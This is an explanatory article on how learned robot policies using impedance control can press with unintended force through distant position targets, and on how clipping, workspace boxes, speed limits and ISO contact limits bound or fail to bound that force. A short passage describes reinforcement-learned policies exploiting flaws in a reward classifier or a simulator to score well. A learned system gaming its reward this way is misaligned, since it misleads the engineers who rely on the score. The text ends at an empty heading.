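# How learned robot policies produce unintended contact forces through distant position targets and clipped actions

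## How a robot turns a commanded position into a force

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes what a robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes touch) and returns the robot's next command. Engineers train it by imitation learning, which fits it to recordings of a person steering the robot, or by reinforcement learning, in which a real or simulated robot tries out actions and a training algorithm favours those that earn a higher score, called the reward. The command is usually a position and rarely a force. Of the learned policies covered in *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of robot learning for tasks that involve contact, 64% output a position for the robot's hand. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) describes position controllers as the dominant interface for learned manipulation.

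A position command produces force because a controller between the policy and the motors makes the arm behave as though a spring connected its hand to the commanded point. If a solid object blocks the hand, the spring stays stretched and the hand presses on the object. A policy that commands a point far behind an obstacle, or keeps commanding motion at the edge of the permitted workspace, can therefore press much harder than its designers intended while the robot stays within every position and speed limit. Most publications on this hazard are design papers that describe it and propose a remedy, and few of them report a measured contact force.

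### Two layers, two speeds

The policy, the upper layer, outputs a target position for the hand or each joint about 10 to 60 times a second. Many papers call this target a setpoint or a reference. The controller, the lower layer, reads the joint sensors about 1,000 times a second and computes a torque (a turning force) for each joint motor.

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package for training robots on real hardware. Its policy issues 10 targets a second and its controller runs at 1,000 steps a second, so each target covers 100 controller steps. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presents the HIL-SERL system, uses the same two rates. Newer policies are generally faster, though not always. The policy in *Imp-ACT* (2026) runs at 50 steps a second, while the one in *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation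 Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) sends 15 commands a second to a controller that also runs at 1,000 steps a second.

Between policy steps, some systems hold the last target fixed, while *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) interpolates linearly from one target to the next to give the motors a smoother signal. In both cases, the policy cannot make a correction until its next step. At 10 steps per second, a hand moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 25 mm between steps. If the hand touches something it was not supposed to touch, the controller alone sets the force until the next policy step.

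### The spring and the damper

The controller in question is usually an impedance controller. The idea dates from 1985, when Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, argued that a robot which touches things should control the relation between motion and force at its hand, because controlling either one alone is not enough. In its common form the relation reads:

force = stiffness × position error + damping × velocity error

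or, in symbols, F = K (x_d − x) + D (v_d − v).

Here x_d is the target position, x is the measured position, and the difference between them is the position error. K is the stiffness, the force the controller adds per metre of position error, in newtons per metre (N/m). Similarly, v_d is the target's velocity, v is the hand's measured velocity, and the difference between them is the velocity error. D is the damping, the force per unit of velocity error, which slows and steadies the motion like a car's shock absorber. Engineers can apply the law to each joint separately, using angles instead of positions and torques instead of forces. If they apply it to the hand, the controller must also convert the hand force into joint torques using the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint speeds to hand speed and changes with the arm's pose.

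Papers write the law in slightly different ways. In one version from Bronars and colleagues, the damping term contains only the measured speed, so it opposes all movement. Luo and colleagues write the position error as measured position minus target. Taken literally, that sign would make the spring push the hand away from its target, so a restoring spring needs the order given above. When the hand and target are both still, both forms of the damping term are zero, and the reversed sign changes only the direction of the computed force.

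The law contains no force measurement. *Impedance and Interaction Control* (Hogan and Buerger, 2005) points out that a simple impedance controller needs only position and speed, so a robot can press on something without measuring how hard it presses. The law also works with a target the hand can't reach. Hogan called the target a "virtual position" and noted that it need not lie inside the robot's workspace. The target sets the direction in which the robot pushes or pulls, but where the hand ends up also depends on its surroundings.

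In free space, the arm can move to the target and nearly eliminate the position error. If the target jumps 50 mm ahead, the spring term accelerates the arm and the damping term slows it as it arrives. At the target, the force is about zero, apart from friction and any arm weight the controller has failed to cancel. If a table top stops the hand short of the target, the position error remains. With the hand still and the target fixed, the damping term is zero, but the spring term equals stiffness times the remaining distance. This sustained force lasts as long as the target stays there. The impact force, the brief peak when a moving hand first hits something, depends instead on the arm's speed and mass and on the hardness of both surfaces, so the spring term alone does not determine it.

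### Why policies command positions

A policy can output joint torques directly, and early work with deep networks often did this. Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019) found in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* that such policies had trouble solving contact tasks robustly, although in principle they should be able to learn them.

The best evidence on safety comes from *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023), which compares 13 action spaces, the sets of commands a policy may output. The researchers trained some 250 policies in simulation to reach a point or push a wooden box across a table, then tested them on a real Franka Panda arm, running the policy at 60 steps a second. They tried extra reward penalties and a higher control frequency, but every torque policy for pushing was jerky or aggressive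 on the real arm, which had to work close to a rigid table. They left torque out of the real pushing trials because it risked damaging the robot.

Part of the reason for this is exploration, because actions are close to random at the start of reinforcement learning. A random torque keeps accelerating the arm until the command changes or something blocks it, whereas a random position target pulls the arm towards a fixed point while damping slows it. The rest comes from moving from simulation to a real machine. A simulated arm never matches the real one exactly, and a position controller measures and corrects the resulting errors a thousand times a second. A torque policy has no such loop beneath it. In the reaching task, the torque policies succeeded in all simulated trials and in 64% of the real ones.

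Position targets did not always beat torque in this comparison, though. Policies that commanded joint positions directly also succeeded in every simulated reaching trial, but in only 6% of the real ones, far behind torque. Policies that commanded joint velocities did best overall. Their controller also acts like a spring, because it adds up the commanded velocities into a position target and tracks that target with the same law.

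Data collection also favors position commands. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* attributes their prevalence largely to how people demonstrate tasks. Demonstrators steer the robot's hand remotely, and the recordings consist of positions.

A policy that can only command positions can press on an object only by setting the target beyond the point of contact. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2024) call this force-from-motion in *The Shortcomings of Force-from-Motion in Robot Learning*. Wiping a table requires a target below the table top, and sliding a block requires one ahead of the block's face. The robot needs this gap between target and position to do its work, so the gap is not a sign of a fault. *GenCHiP* (2024), a paper on automatically writing robot programs for assembly tasks, recommends a low stiffness to keep such contact gentle.

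Some policies set the stiffness as well as the target position. In *Imp-ACT*, one of the 11 numbers in each command is the stiffness along the direction of motion. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, a policy that controlled stiffness earned more reward than the alternatives at wiping a surface in simulation, though following a path in free space and opening a door did not require it. With these policies, the sustained force is the learned stiffness times the distance to the learned target, so an error in either the stiffness or the target can make the force too large.

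### Four quantities to clip

Clipping replaces a value outside a permitted range by the nearest permitted value. On the way from policy to motor, engineers can clip four quantities:

- The policy's increment is the distance by which a single command may move the target; *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* has a limit of 75 mm per step.
- The target is the commanded position itself, which engineers often confine to a workspace box, the region in which the hand or its target may be.
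- The position error is the gap between target and measured position, and a clip on it inside the fast loop amounts to target limiting, that is, keeping the target within a fixed distance of the hand.
- The joint torque is the controller's final output, and a motor for which the controller computes more torque than it may deliver is in torque saturation.

A clip on the increment or the target limits where the commanded position can go and how quickly. Only clips on the position error and the torque act directly on the force.

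### Where an unintended force comes from

Random exploration is the simplest cause of unintended force. During reinforcement learning, some target positions land behind hard objects by chance, and the hand presses on those objects. These forces occur mostly during training and should become rarer as the policy converges. They are why Luo and colleagues want a controller that is safe even when the actions are random.

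When a task needs some force, the policy can also apply more than the parts can take. Luo and colleagues give the example of inserting a component into a circuit board, where an overly stiff controller might bend the fragile pins. Unless the reward, the demonstrations or the controller discourages the excess force, training favours neither a 10 N push nor a 30 N push if both seat the part.

The remaining origin is a learned exploit, which is behaviour that scores well because of a flaw in the reward or the simulator. Many robots get their reward from a classifier, a network that estimates from camera images the probability that the task is done. Reinforcement learning can find states where this estimate is wrongly high. Luo and colleagues present this as a known risk, not as something their robot did, and offer a training method that counters it by adding the states the policy visits to the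 classifier's examples of failure.

Control software on a real robot often includes a rate limiter, which keeps commands within the arm's limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Simulators rarely have one, and a policy trained without it can learn to break those limits. In the 13-way comparison by Aljalbout and colleagues, the policies that directly commanded joint positions scored 100% on the measure of such violations in both tasks. Adding the rate limiter to the simulator was not a workable fix because learning deteriorated badly. A policy could plausibly learn to produce excessive contact forces in the same way, but this result concerns limits on motion and includes no force measurements.

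Calling a behavior an "exploit" does not imply that the policy intends it. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, so if a flaw lets hard pressing earn more reward, the policy will press hard more often, even if it has no representation of the flaw. A force sensor cannot distinguish 50 N caused by a stray target from 50 N caused by an exploit, so telling them apart requires the training history.

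The sustained force is the controller's stiffness multiplied by the position error. If the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the target is 20 mm behind a rigid table top, the hand rests on the surface with a position error of 0.020 m, and the controller presses with 1,000 × 0.020 = 20 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The actual force would differ slightly because joint friction can add or subtract some force and no table is perfectly rigid. If the surface compresses, the hand sinks towards the target and the error shrinks. On foam as stiff as the controller, the hand would sink 10 mm and the force would settle at 10 N.

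## One joint pushing a block: why position and speed limits do not bound force

The 20 N on the table top came from a known stiffness and a known target, but a designer has to choose the stiffness and any limits on the target before knowing where the robot will touch something or how hard it will have to push. Aljalbout and colleagues' 2024 paper on force-from-motion examines that choice for a robot with a single sliding joint. The paper makes a short argument without an experiment, but its example is simple enough to check by hand.

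### The block and the spring

The joint slides along a line between two end points, q_min and q_max, and has to push a cube to a mark on that line. Friction holds the cube in place until the joint pushes with some minimum force, F_min, which depends on the cube's mass and on the surfaces. The policy outputs a target position q_d within the joint's range, and an impedance controller turns it into a force. Aljalbout and colleagues leave out the damping. The force is then K (q_d − q), where q is the measured position, and the cube moves only if

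K ≥ F_min / (q_d − q).

The difficulty is that the denominator, the largest possible position error, shrinks as the joint advances. The target cannot exceed q_max, so the error is at most the distance left to the end of the joint's travel.

Suppose the joint has 0.5 m of travel and the cube needs 20 N to move. With the target at the far end, the joint needs a stiffness of at least 20 / 0.5 = 40 N/m to move the cube from the start position. At that stiffness, the force drops below 20 N as soon as the joint moves, and halfway along it is at most 10 N. Pushing the cube to within 50 mm of the end requires 400 N/m, and pushing it to within 10 mm requires 2,000 N/m.

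That stiffness also applies at the start of the travel. If the policy sets its target at the far end while the joint is still at the start, the controller calls for 200 N at 400 N/m, ten times what the cube needs, and 1,000 N at 2,000 N/m. The position limits have to allow this target because the policy needs it later to finish the push. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a stiff joint is also poorly suited to tasks that call for compliance and to work near people, and that jittery targets can push its controller into the force limit and make it unstable.

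The alternative is to let the policy set targets beyond the joint's physical end. If targets may lie up to 0.5 m past it, a stiffness of 40 N/m is enough everywhere along the travel, giving at most 20 N at the end and 40 N at the start. On force alone, this is the better option in the example. The drawback is that if the cube is missing or slips away, the joint heads for a point it cannot reach and runs into its end stop. Aljalbout and colleagues call this a trade-off between task feasibility and hardware safety. Low stiffness does not rule out large forces either, because a soft spring pushes as hard as a stiff one if the target is far enough away.

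According to the same paper, policies that command velocities suffer less from the problem. A better explanation than the paper's is that the range of velocity commands does not shrink near the end of the travel, so the policy can command 0.1 m/s at any point along the line. The paper's explanation is that feasible velocities are typically larger numbers than joint ranges and so enlarge the denominator, but this compares metres per second with metres, so the size of the numbers proves little.

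### A box for the target and a box for the hand

The usual safeguard is a workspace box, which engineers can apply to the target or to the hand's measured position. The choice matters a great deal during contact.

If the target is clipped to a box, the policy cannot command a position beyond the box's edge. When the hand rests on a rigid surface inside the box, at a distance d from that edge, the position error cannot exceed d, so the sustained force is at most K × d. With a stiffness K of 1,000 N/m and the edge 30 mm behind the surface, the limit is 30 N, which many tasks can tolerate.

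If the edge lies 0.5 m behind the surface, the same formula gives 500 N, but the joint's torque may saturate before the force gets that high. A joint whose axis lies 0.5 m from the line of the push would need 250 N·m to produce 500 N. If its motor is limited to 80 N·m, the push stops growing at about 160 N. The torque limit then also limits the force, although whoever set it probably had the motor in mind, not the object in front of the hand.

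The 30 N figure also assumes that the designers know where the surface is. They can place the lower edge of a box just under a table top, but the box has to be roomy in the other directions for the robot to do useful work. If an unexpected object is in the middle of a box 0.6 m wide, a target at the edge is 0.3 m away, and the hand could press on the object with up to 300 N. Targets at the edge may not be rare, because clipping can concentrate more of a policy's targets on the borders of the permitted range, as Aljalbout and colleagues note in their comparison of 13 action spaces.

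Limiting the measured position to a box does not bound the force once something blocks the robot. The software checks only where the hand is, so a hand pressing on an object inside the box passes the check at every step, whether the target is 10 mm or 2 m behind the object. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the controller commands 2,000 N for the second target. The check can trip only after the hand has left the box, which usually means the object has broken or slid away.

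When stretched, the controller's virtual spring stores energy as a real one does, equal to half the stiffness times the square of the position error. For an error of 30 mm at 1,000 N/m, this is 0.45 J, about five times the kinetic energy of a 3 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s (0.09 J). If the obstacle gives way, the controller can turn the stored energy into speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, describes controllers that limit both the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in the virtual spring by lowering the stiffness as needed.

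### A blocked robot obeys every speed limit

A blocked hand has zero speed, so it satisfies even the strictest limit on measured speed. It can still push with any force that the position target and the motors allow.

Limiting how fast the target may move does somewhat better. Suppose the target can advance at no more than 0.05 m/s, which is slow, and keeps advancing after the hand meets a rigid wall. Each second adds 50 mm to the position error, which adds 50 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. After two seconds the hand presses with 100 N, and after ten seconds the controller commands 500 N. (If the damping term includes the target's velocity, it adds a constant force, which would be 5 N with a damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre.) This is the simplest form of windup, and it continues until the target stops or reaches a clip, or a motor saturates. In the earlier example, where the edge of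 the target box is 30 mm behind the surface, the force stops growing after 0.6 seconds, at 30 N. The speed limit only changes how long the robot takes to reach the final force, which the box determines.

The delay is useful if the robot can react to contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments (2024)* reports that the first systems for safe contact with people estimated the external force from motor currents and stopped the robot when they detected contact. Suppose such a detector trips at 20 N and the robot needs another 0.1 seconds to halt the target. The force then reaches about 25 N at a target speed of 0.05 m/s and about 45 N at 0.25 m/s. Without a detector, moving the target slowly only delays a large force.

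### The first hundredth of a second

Speed does govern the impact force, but it is only one of three quantities that do. The derivation needs one step. A hand with effective mass m moves at speed v and hits a fixed surface that deforms like a spring with contact stiffness k. This k belongs to the materials that touch, such as metal, plastic or skin, and has nothing to do with the controller's K. At the moment of greatest compression, the hand has stopped and all of its kinetic energy sits in the contact spring:

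½ m v² = F² / (2k), so F = v √(k m).

For a speed of 0.25 m/s, a contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m and an effective mass of 3 kg, the peak force is 0.25 × √150,000, or about 97 N. This peak comes about 12 milliseconds after first contact, when the surface has compressed by about 2 mm. A policy that issues ten targets a second cannot respond within that time. The controller can respond, but with a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m, those 2 mm change its spring force by only about 2 N, so it is reasonable to leave that force out of the formula when the target is close by.

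Ignoring the controller's force during the collision is less reasonable when the target is far away. If the controller keeps pushing with a steady 30 N, it adds energy while the surface compresses, and the peak force becomes 30 + √(30² + k m v²), or about 131 N. A distant target can therefore raise the impact force as well as the sustained force, even at the same speed.

At the same 0.25 m/s, a contact ten times as stiff raises the 97 N to about 306 N, and one ten times as soft lowers it to about 31 N. A speed limit bounds the impact force only if the mass and contact stiffness are also known, and the stiffness varies with what the robot touches. The effective mass, which is the inertia the arm presents at the point of contact, is also hard to determine because it changes with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. According to Zanella and colleagues, flexible joints and links, and sometimes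 the control method, also affect it. The common approximation is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus its load. For a Franka Panda arm without a gripper, they calculate 5.5 kg this way, which would raise the 97 N to about 132 N. They cite earlier experiments in which the approximation was often too cautious but missed some local effects that could be hazardous.

### What the ISO standards limit

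The most detailed published limits on robot contact concern people. For industrial robots, the main reference is ISO 10218-2, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Its second edition (ISO, 2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. The standard covers speed and force in separate clauses. One is on monitoring speed limits, and another is on power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person while moving as long as the contact stays within set limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions. It lists a "reduced speed" of at most 250 mm/s under the speed clause and notes a new requirement to measure forces and pressures during contact. The contact limits are in an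 annex that ISO labels informative, so they are guidance.

The values depend on the kind of contact. In the 2016 specification, ISO defined contact as quasi-static when a moving part of the robot can clamp a body part against something else, and as transient when the person can recoil. Quasi-static contact corresponds roughly to sustained force, and transient contact to impact force. Force and pressure also have separate limits. According to the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV, 2019), the force limits apply to blunt robot surfaces and the pressure limits to semi-sharp ones.

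Zanella and colleagues trace ISO's limits to a study at the University of Mainz, which pressed an instrument slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The limits for transient contact are twice the quasi-static ones, except at the skull, forehead and face, where they are the same. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces (2022)* gives 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that. ISO expected the values to change, and Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested over 100 people with impacts and pinches and derived limits for the same 29 places.

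The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit using the impact formula above. Because a person's body part can move away, the mass in the formula is replaced by the reduced mass, μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H), where m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the body part's. The permitted speed is then F_max / √(k μ). For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066 (2023)* lists a limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg. For the Panda arm, with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, the permitted speed is 0.15 m/s. At the standard's reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the peak force would be about 107 N.

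The chest tolerates more than the face. *Safe physical HRI (2019)* calculates a speed limit of 0.50 m/s for a robot with 23.9 kg of moving parts and a contact area of 1 cm². The same paper interprets the specification as forbidding head contact at any energy above zero, and slides from Fraunhofer IFF also describe impacts to the head and neck as not allowed. The face figures are still useful as a worst case, because if a robot cannot detect which part of a person it might hit, its limits have to protect the most sensitive part.

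Clamping lowers the permitted speeds, because the body part cannot recoil and the robot's full effective mass goes into the formula. Zanella and colleagues find that a Panda arm that might trap a face against something should approach at no more than 0.10 m/s. They note that the specification does not include clamping in its speed formula and relies on lower force limits instead. It also leaves unclear which limit applies to a short blow against a trapped body part. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) list five possible interpretations of such a contact in a paper named after the specification, *ISO/TS 15066*. If a Panda arm strikes a trapped hand at 0.25 m/s, and the hand has the 75 N/mm stiffness that they take from the specification, the peak force is about 161 N. The robot would pass under the 280 N limit for brief contact but fail under the 140 N limit for clamping.

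None of these speed calculations includes the robot's position target. A robot can approach a trapped hand at a permitted speed, stop against it, and keep pressing with the force its position error produces. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 140 mm behind the hand produces 140 N, and the 65 N face limit corresponds to 65 mm. A target advancing at 0.05 m/s moves 140 mm in 2.8 seconds.

The quasi-static limits do apply to that force, and the 2025 requirement to measure contact should catch it if the test reproduces the targets that the policy would set. An engineer can arrange this for a programmed path, but a learned policy may respond to an unexpected contact with targets that no test covered. Sustained contact also receives little attention in the standards, according to Zanella and colleagues, who have in mind people and robots carrying or assembling something together.

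A modest force can also exceed a pressure limit. The chest calculation in *Safe physical HRI* uses 240 N/cm² for transient contact, so the quasi-static limit should be about half that. The 30 N from the tight target box would exceed it if the robot pressed through an area smaller than 5 mm by 5 mm, such as the corner of a tool.

The standard applies only to industrial settings closed to the public, including laboratories and warehouses. It does not cover consumer robots, medical robots or service robots that the public can access. Its limits are meant to protect people, so a robot could meet them all and still bend the pins of a circuit board.

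### Should the policy command force instead?

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude from the sliding joint that policies need what they call interaction-explicit action spaces, in which commands directly control the force or stiffness of a contact. The block example supports this. A policy that could command 25 N would move the 20 N cube anywhere along the line, and the designer could limit the force by clipping the command at, say, 40 N, without working out where the cube might be.

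A force command, however, does not limit motion. If the cube is missing, a constant 25 N accelerates the joint towards its end stop, and only damping or a speed limit slows it. Joint torque is the most direct force interface, and the group's torque policies for pushing were, as described earlier, too aggressive for the real arm. Aljalbout and colleagues propose interfaces that add control over force but keep a feedback loop beneath the policy, so the torque result does not refute their proposal. It does show that giving a policy control over force does not by itself prevent overly aggressive behaviour.

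They also concede that the problem largely disappears with light objects, slippery surfaces and little contact with people. Almost any action space will do then, they write, citing their comparison of 13 action spaces. The simulated results support this, since each of the 12 action spaces other than torque pushed the wooden box to its goal in at least 86% of trials. On the real arm, however, success rates ranged from 4% to 96%, with direct joint positions again lowest and a variant of joint velocities highest, so the choice mattered a great deal even for a box on a table.

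Those failures do not show that the policies lacked force, because the study did not measure contact forces. Aljalbout and colleagues found that action spaces with a smaller gap between the target and the position reached one step later transferred better to the real arm. That gap is closely related to the position error that stretches the controller's spring. Limiting the position error could therefore improve transfer and limit contact force without changing what the policy commands, although it would also cap how heavy a cube the robot can push. The paper counts the ease of generating high forces as an advantage of joint velocity commands, but the same ease is a hazard if the robot hits someone's arm.

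Aljalbout and colleagues also concede that demonstrations for force-commanding policies are hard to collect, and that the literature lacks action spaces of this kind that can learn from imitation. The first claim holds for the common methods. For instance, when a person guides the arm by hand, the recording contains only the robot's movement, as *Force Generative Imitation Learning (2026)* points out. The second claim goes too far, because *Time Series Motion Generation Considering Long Short-Term Motion (2019)* already used bilateral control, in which the operator moves one robot, a second robot copies it at the workpiece, and the pair records the operator's force and the reaction force separately. This method requires a second robot for every demonstration.

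*Force Generative Imitation Learning* tries to avoid that drawback when the robot learns a new motion. A slow upper layer supplies a path from either hand guiding or a large pretrained model, and a fast lower layer, trained with bilateral control, generates force commands to suit that path. The researchers found that memory inside the fast loop could make the robot less stable, so they kept the memory in the upper layer. They tested the system on handwriting with a real robot, which is very different from the heavy, high-friction pushing that concerns Aljalbout and colleagues.

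Even good force data may not be enough. *Ctrl-F (2026)* presents a humanoid robot whose policy issues explicit force commands. Its training combines reinforcement learning with imitation of an analytical model that calculates when to apply force and how much. The paper reports that when a policy was trained by imitation alone, matching the model's force commands did not guarantee that the force reached the object. Dragging a crate was the exception, because it takes a nearly constant pull that depends on the crate's weight and the floor's friction, which the model already calculates. This is the sliding-joint problem again, and it seems to be the easy case for force commands. Policies trained by reinforcement learning without the model failed in ways that varied between runs. On motions that alternate between carrying a load and moving freely, some commanded force throughout and others not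 at all. Those that commanded it throughout pushed in phases that call for no force, despite controlling force explicitly.

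## A target set far away: the SERL and HIL-SERL controllers

A box around the target bounds the sustained force only if the designers know how far behind the surface its edge lies. Target limiting does not require this, because it limits the target's distance from the hand's current position. Later robot learning papers cite the version in SERL, a software package that Luo and colleagues published in January 2024.

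### One command for a hundred controller steps

Each SERL command is a displacement from the hand's current pose (its position and orientation), and the controller moves the hand toward the resulting target for 100 steps. Luo and colleagues warn that if the target is far from the current pose, an arm touching something can hit it violently or damage it.

Suppose the controller has a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a damping of 90 newton-seconds per metre, plausible values for an arm that has to place things precisely. If the hand rests on a table and a random action puts the target 50 mm below the surface, the controller commands 100 N until the next action arrives a tenth of a second later. A second such action does not increase the force, because the policy sets each target relative to the hand's current position, not the previous target. But it keeps the force at 100 N for another tenth of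 a second, and a policy that explores for twenty minutes can produce many such actions.

### Clipping the error in the fast loop

Luo and colleagues clip the position error to a maximum, Δ, inside the fast loop. Every millisecond, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It reads the joint angles and calculates the hand's pose.
2. It subtracts that pose from the target to get the position error.
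3. If the error is larger than Δ, it uses Δ instead.
4. It multiplies the result by the stiffness, adds the damping, and converts the force into joint torques.

With a Δ of 10 mm, the hand on the table presses with 2,000 N/m × 0.010 m = 20 N, whether the policy put the target 50 mm or half a metre below the surface. The clip changes only the copy of the target that the controller uses to calculate the force. The policy's own target stays where it was, so if the obstacle disappears, the hand moves towards that target. The clip acts whenever the hand trails the target by more than Δ, for whatever reason. Luo and colleagues write that the controller enforces the limit whenever the arm is in contact, but nothing in this scheme detects contact.

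The released controller is a package for ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework for robots), and it has a separate limit for each direction. The package's example script, *test.py*, sets six limits for translation and six for rotation. An engineer could therefore allow a firm push downwards and only a gentle one sideways. If all the limits are equal, the region where the target may lie is a cube around the hand, and its corners are √3 times as far away as its faces. A push along one axis would then stop at 20 N, but a push towards a corner could reach 35 N.

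### The formal bound and the practical one

Luo and colleagues give this bound on the force from the spring and damper:

F ≤ k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

Here k_p is the stiffness, k_d is the damping and f is the controller's rate, 1,000 steps a second. The spring term is at most k_pΔ because the clipped error never exceeds Δ. The clipped error always lies between −Δ and +Δ, so it can change by at most 2Δ in one step of 1/f seconds. Its rate of change is therefore at most 2Δf, and multiplying by k_d gives the damping term.

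For a Δ of 10 mm, the spring term is 20 N and the damping term is 2 × 90 × 0.010 × 1,000 = 1,800 N. A limit of 1,820 N would give no protection. The damping term is calculated for an error changing at 20 m/s, which could happen only if the target jumped from one side of the hand to the other within a millisecond. Even then, the force would last for a single step, and the motors would saturate long before reaching it. The damping term also grows with the controller's rate, so running the loop twice as fast would double the term without making the robot any more dangerous.

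When the hand is at rest against a rigid object, only the 20 N spring term remains, so a designer can use 20 N as the sustained force.

In the version from Bronars and colleagues, the damping term contains only the measured speed, so a jump in the target does not affect it. *CRISP* (San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form, as does *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training policies in simulation for use on real robots. At 0.25 m/s, this kind of damping produces 22.5 N against the direction of motion. It reduces the push while the hand moves towards its target, and adds to it only when something drives the hand the other way. A person who shoved the arm back at that speed would meet up to 42.5 N.

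### How fast the hand can still move

Luo and colleagues argue that the clip does not hold up free motion as long as

M · Δ ≥ |a|_max,

where M is the number of controller steps per policy step and |a|_max is the largest displacement the policy may command. In each of the 100 steps, the controller can place the target Δ ahead of the hand's latest position, so over a whole policy step the target can advance by 100 Δ. With a Δ of 10 mm, that is a full metre, far more than any sensible action.

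The condition is too generous, because it assumes that the hand closes the entire gap every millisecond. A metre in a tenth of a second is 10 m/s. In reality, the clip limits the force that drives the arm as well as the force with which it presses. If the damping acts on the measured speed, the hand stops accelerating when the damping cancels the spring, at a speed of

v = k_p Δ / k_d = 20 / 90 ≈ 0.22 m/s.

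That is 22 mm per policy step. If a policy commands a 50 mm step, the robot moves less than half that distance, even though the condition holds with a factor of 20 to spare. Reaching 0.5 m/s would require a Δ of 22.5 mm, and the sustained force could then rise to 45 N. The clip therefore leaves a trade-off between speed and force, although a much milder one than there would be without it.

The example script is consistent with this. It sets the limit to 5 mm, then raises the target by 20 mm every 0.2 seconds, and displays a message to expect slower motion because the limit caps the force. At the gains assumed here, a 5 mm limit allows about 0.11 m/s, only slightly faster than the target's 0.1 m/s.

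### Micrometres or millimetres

Luo and colleagues also write that a circuit board may tolerate only a very small force and so require a very small Δ, "usually on the order of micrometers". The formulas don't support this. The table applies them with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, damping of 90 newton-seconds per metre and 1,000 steps a second.

| Limit Δ | Sustained push, k_p Δ | Damping term of the formal bound, 2 k_d Δ f | Top speed in free motion, k_p Δ / k_d |
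|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | 0.02 N | 1.8 N | 0.2 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 N | 180 N | 22 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 10 N | 900 N | 110 mm/s |
| 10 mm | 20 N | 1,800 N | 220 mm/s |
| 50 mm | 100 N | 9,000 N | 1,100 mm/s |

With a limit of ten micrometres, the controller could push with only 0.02 N, the weight of about two grams. Pushing a connector into its socket typically takes newtons, and friction in the joints would probably stop the arm from moving at all. To produce useful forces with such a small limit, the stiffness would have to be hundreds of times higher. For example, 10 N would require 1,000,000 N/m.

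The 5 mm in the example script is a far more plausible setting, though it may not be the package's default. ROS's *Changelog for package serl_franka_controllers* (2024) records a change to the default but not the number. Luo and colleagues may have been thinking of the distance the hand covers in one controller step, which is 100 micrometres at 0.1 m/s.

### Smaller actions, softer springs and force sensors

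The simplest alternative is to clip the policy's action. In SERL this would also limit the force, because each action starts from the hand's current pose. Luo and colleagues object that tiny actions would make training extremely slow or unstable, since the robot would need many steps to reach the insertion point. With a limit of ten micrometres per action, travelling 100 mm would take 10,000 actions, or about 17 minutes.

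The objection is weaker with a realistic limit. At 5 mm per action, the same trip takes 20 actions, or two seconds, at 50 mm/s. Target limiting at 5 mm allows about 110 mm/s with the gains above, roughly twice the speed for the same sustained force. This is still an advantage when the robot has to repeat the trip hundreds of times during training.

A lower stiffness would also reduce the force, but Luo and colleagues reject it because it makes the arm less accurate. Friction and errors in the model of the arm's weight act on the hand like a small extra load, and the spring stretches until it balances that load. A 4 N load leaves an error of 2 mm at 2,000 N/m and 20 mm at 200 N/m. Luo and colleagues add that a controller that is too compliant may struggle to move a part into position quickly. With target limiting, an engineer can pick the stiffness for accuracy and then set Δ to the largest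 acceptable force divided by that stiffness. In the package's README, on the ROS Index page for *serl_franka_controllers*, the developers describe the same aim of high gain for accuracy without excess force in contact.

The best numbers on accuracy come from CRISP, a set of open-source controllers from the Technical University of Munich. San José Pro and colleagues gave a real Franka FR3 arm a randomly generated target pose and measured how far from it the hand came to rest. The hand stopped 4.73 mm away with an ordinary impedance controller and 0.81 mm away with one that clips the error. The clip itself did not make the arm more accurate. According to CRISP's *Available controllers*, the clipped configuration is much stiffer, and the developers consider that stiffness safe because of the clip. If both controllers faced the same friction, the ratio of the errors would imply that the clipped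 one was nearly six times as stiff. The arm moved in free space, so the experiment did not test contact force.

The clip also reduces the energy that the arm can release if an obstacle gives way. With the target 50 mm behind a surface and no clip, a 2,000 N/m spring stores 2.5 J. With a 10 mm clip, the controller can do at most 0.9 J of work on the way to the target (20 N over 40 mm, plus 0.1 J over the last 10 mm). Damping on the measured speed also prevents the controller from driving the hand faster than 0.22 m/s.

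Luo and colleagues have two objections to using a force sensor instead. The sensors can be noisy, and the right hardware and calibration are hard to get. Even with a good force threshold, they say, it is difficult to design motions that respect it and still let the policy learn. Their policy's inputs include force and torque readings, so the readings were good enough to learn from, though perhaps not to serve as a safety limit. Later work has weakened the second objection, as some systems now adjust their limits to the measured force while the robot works.

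### Forces the bound does not cover

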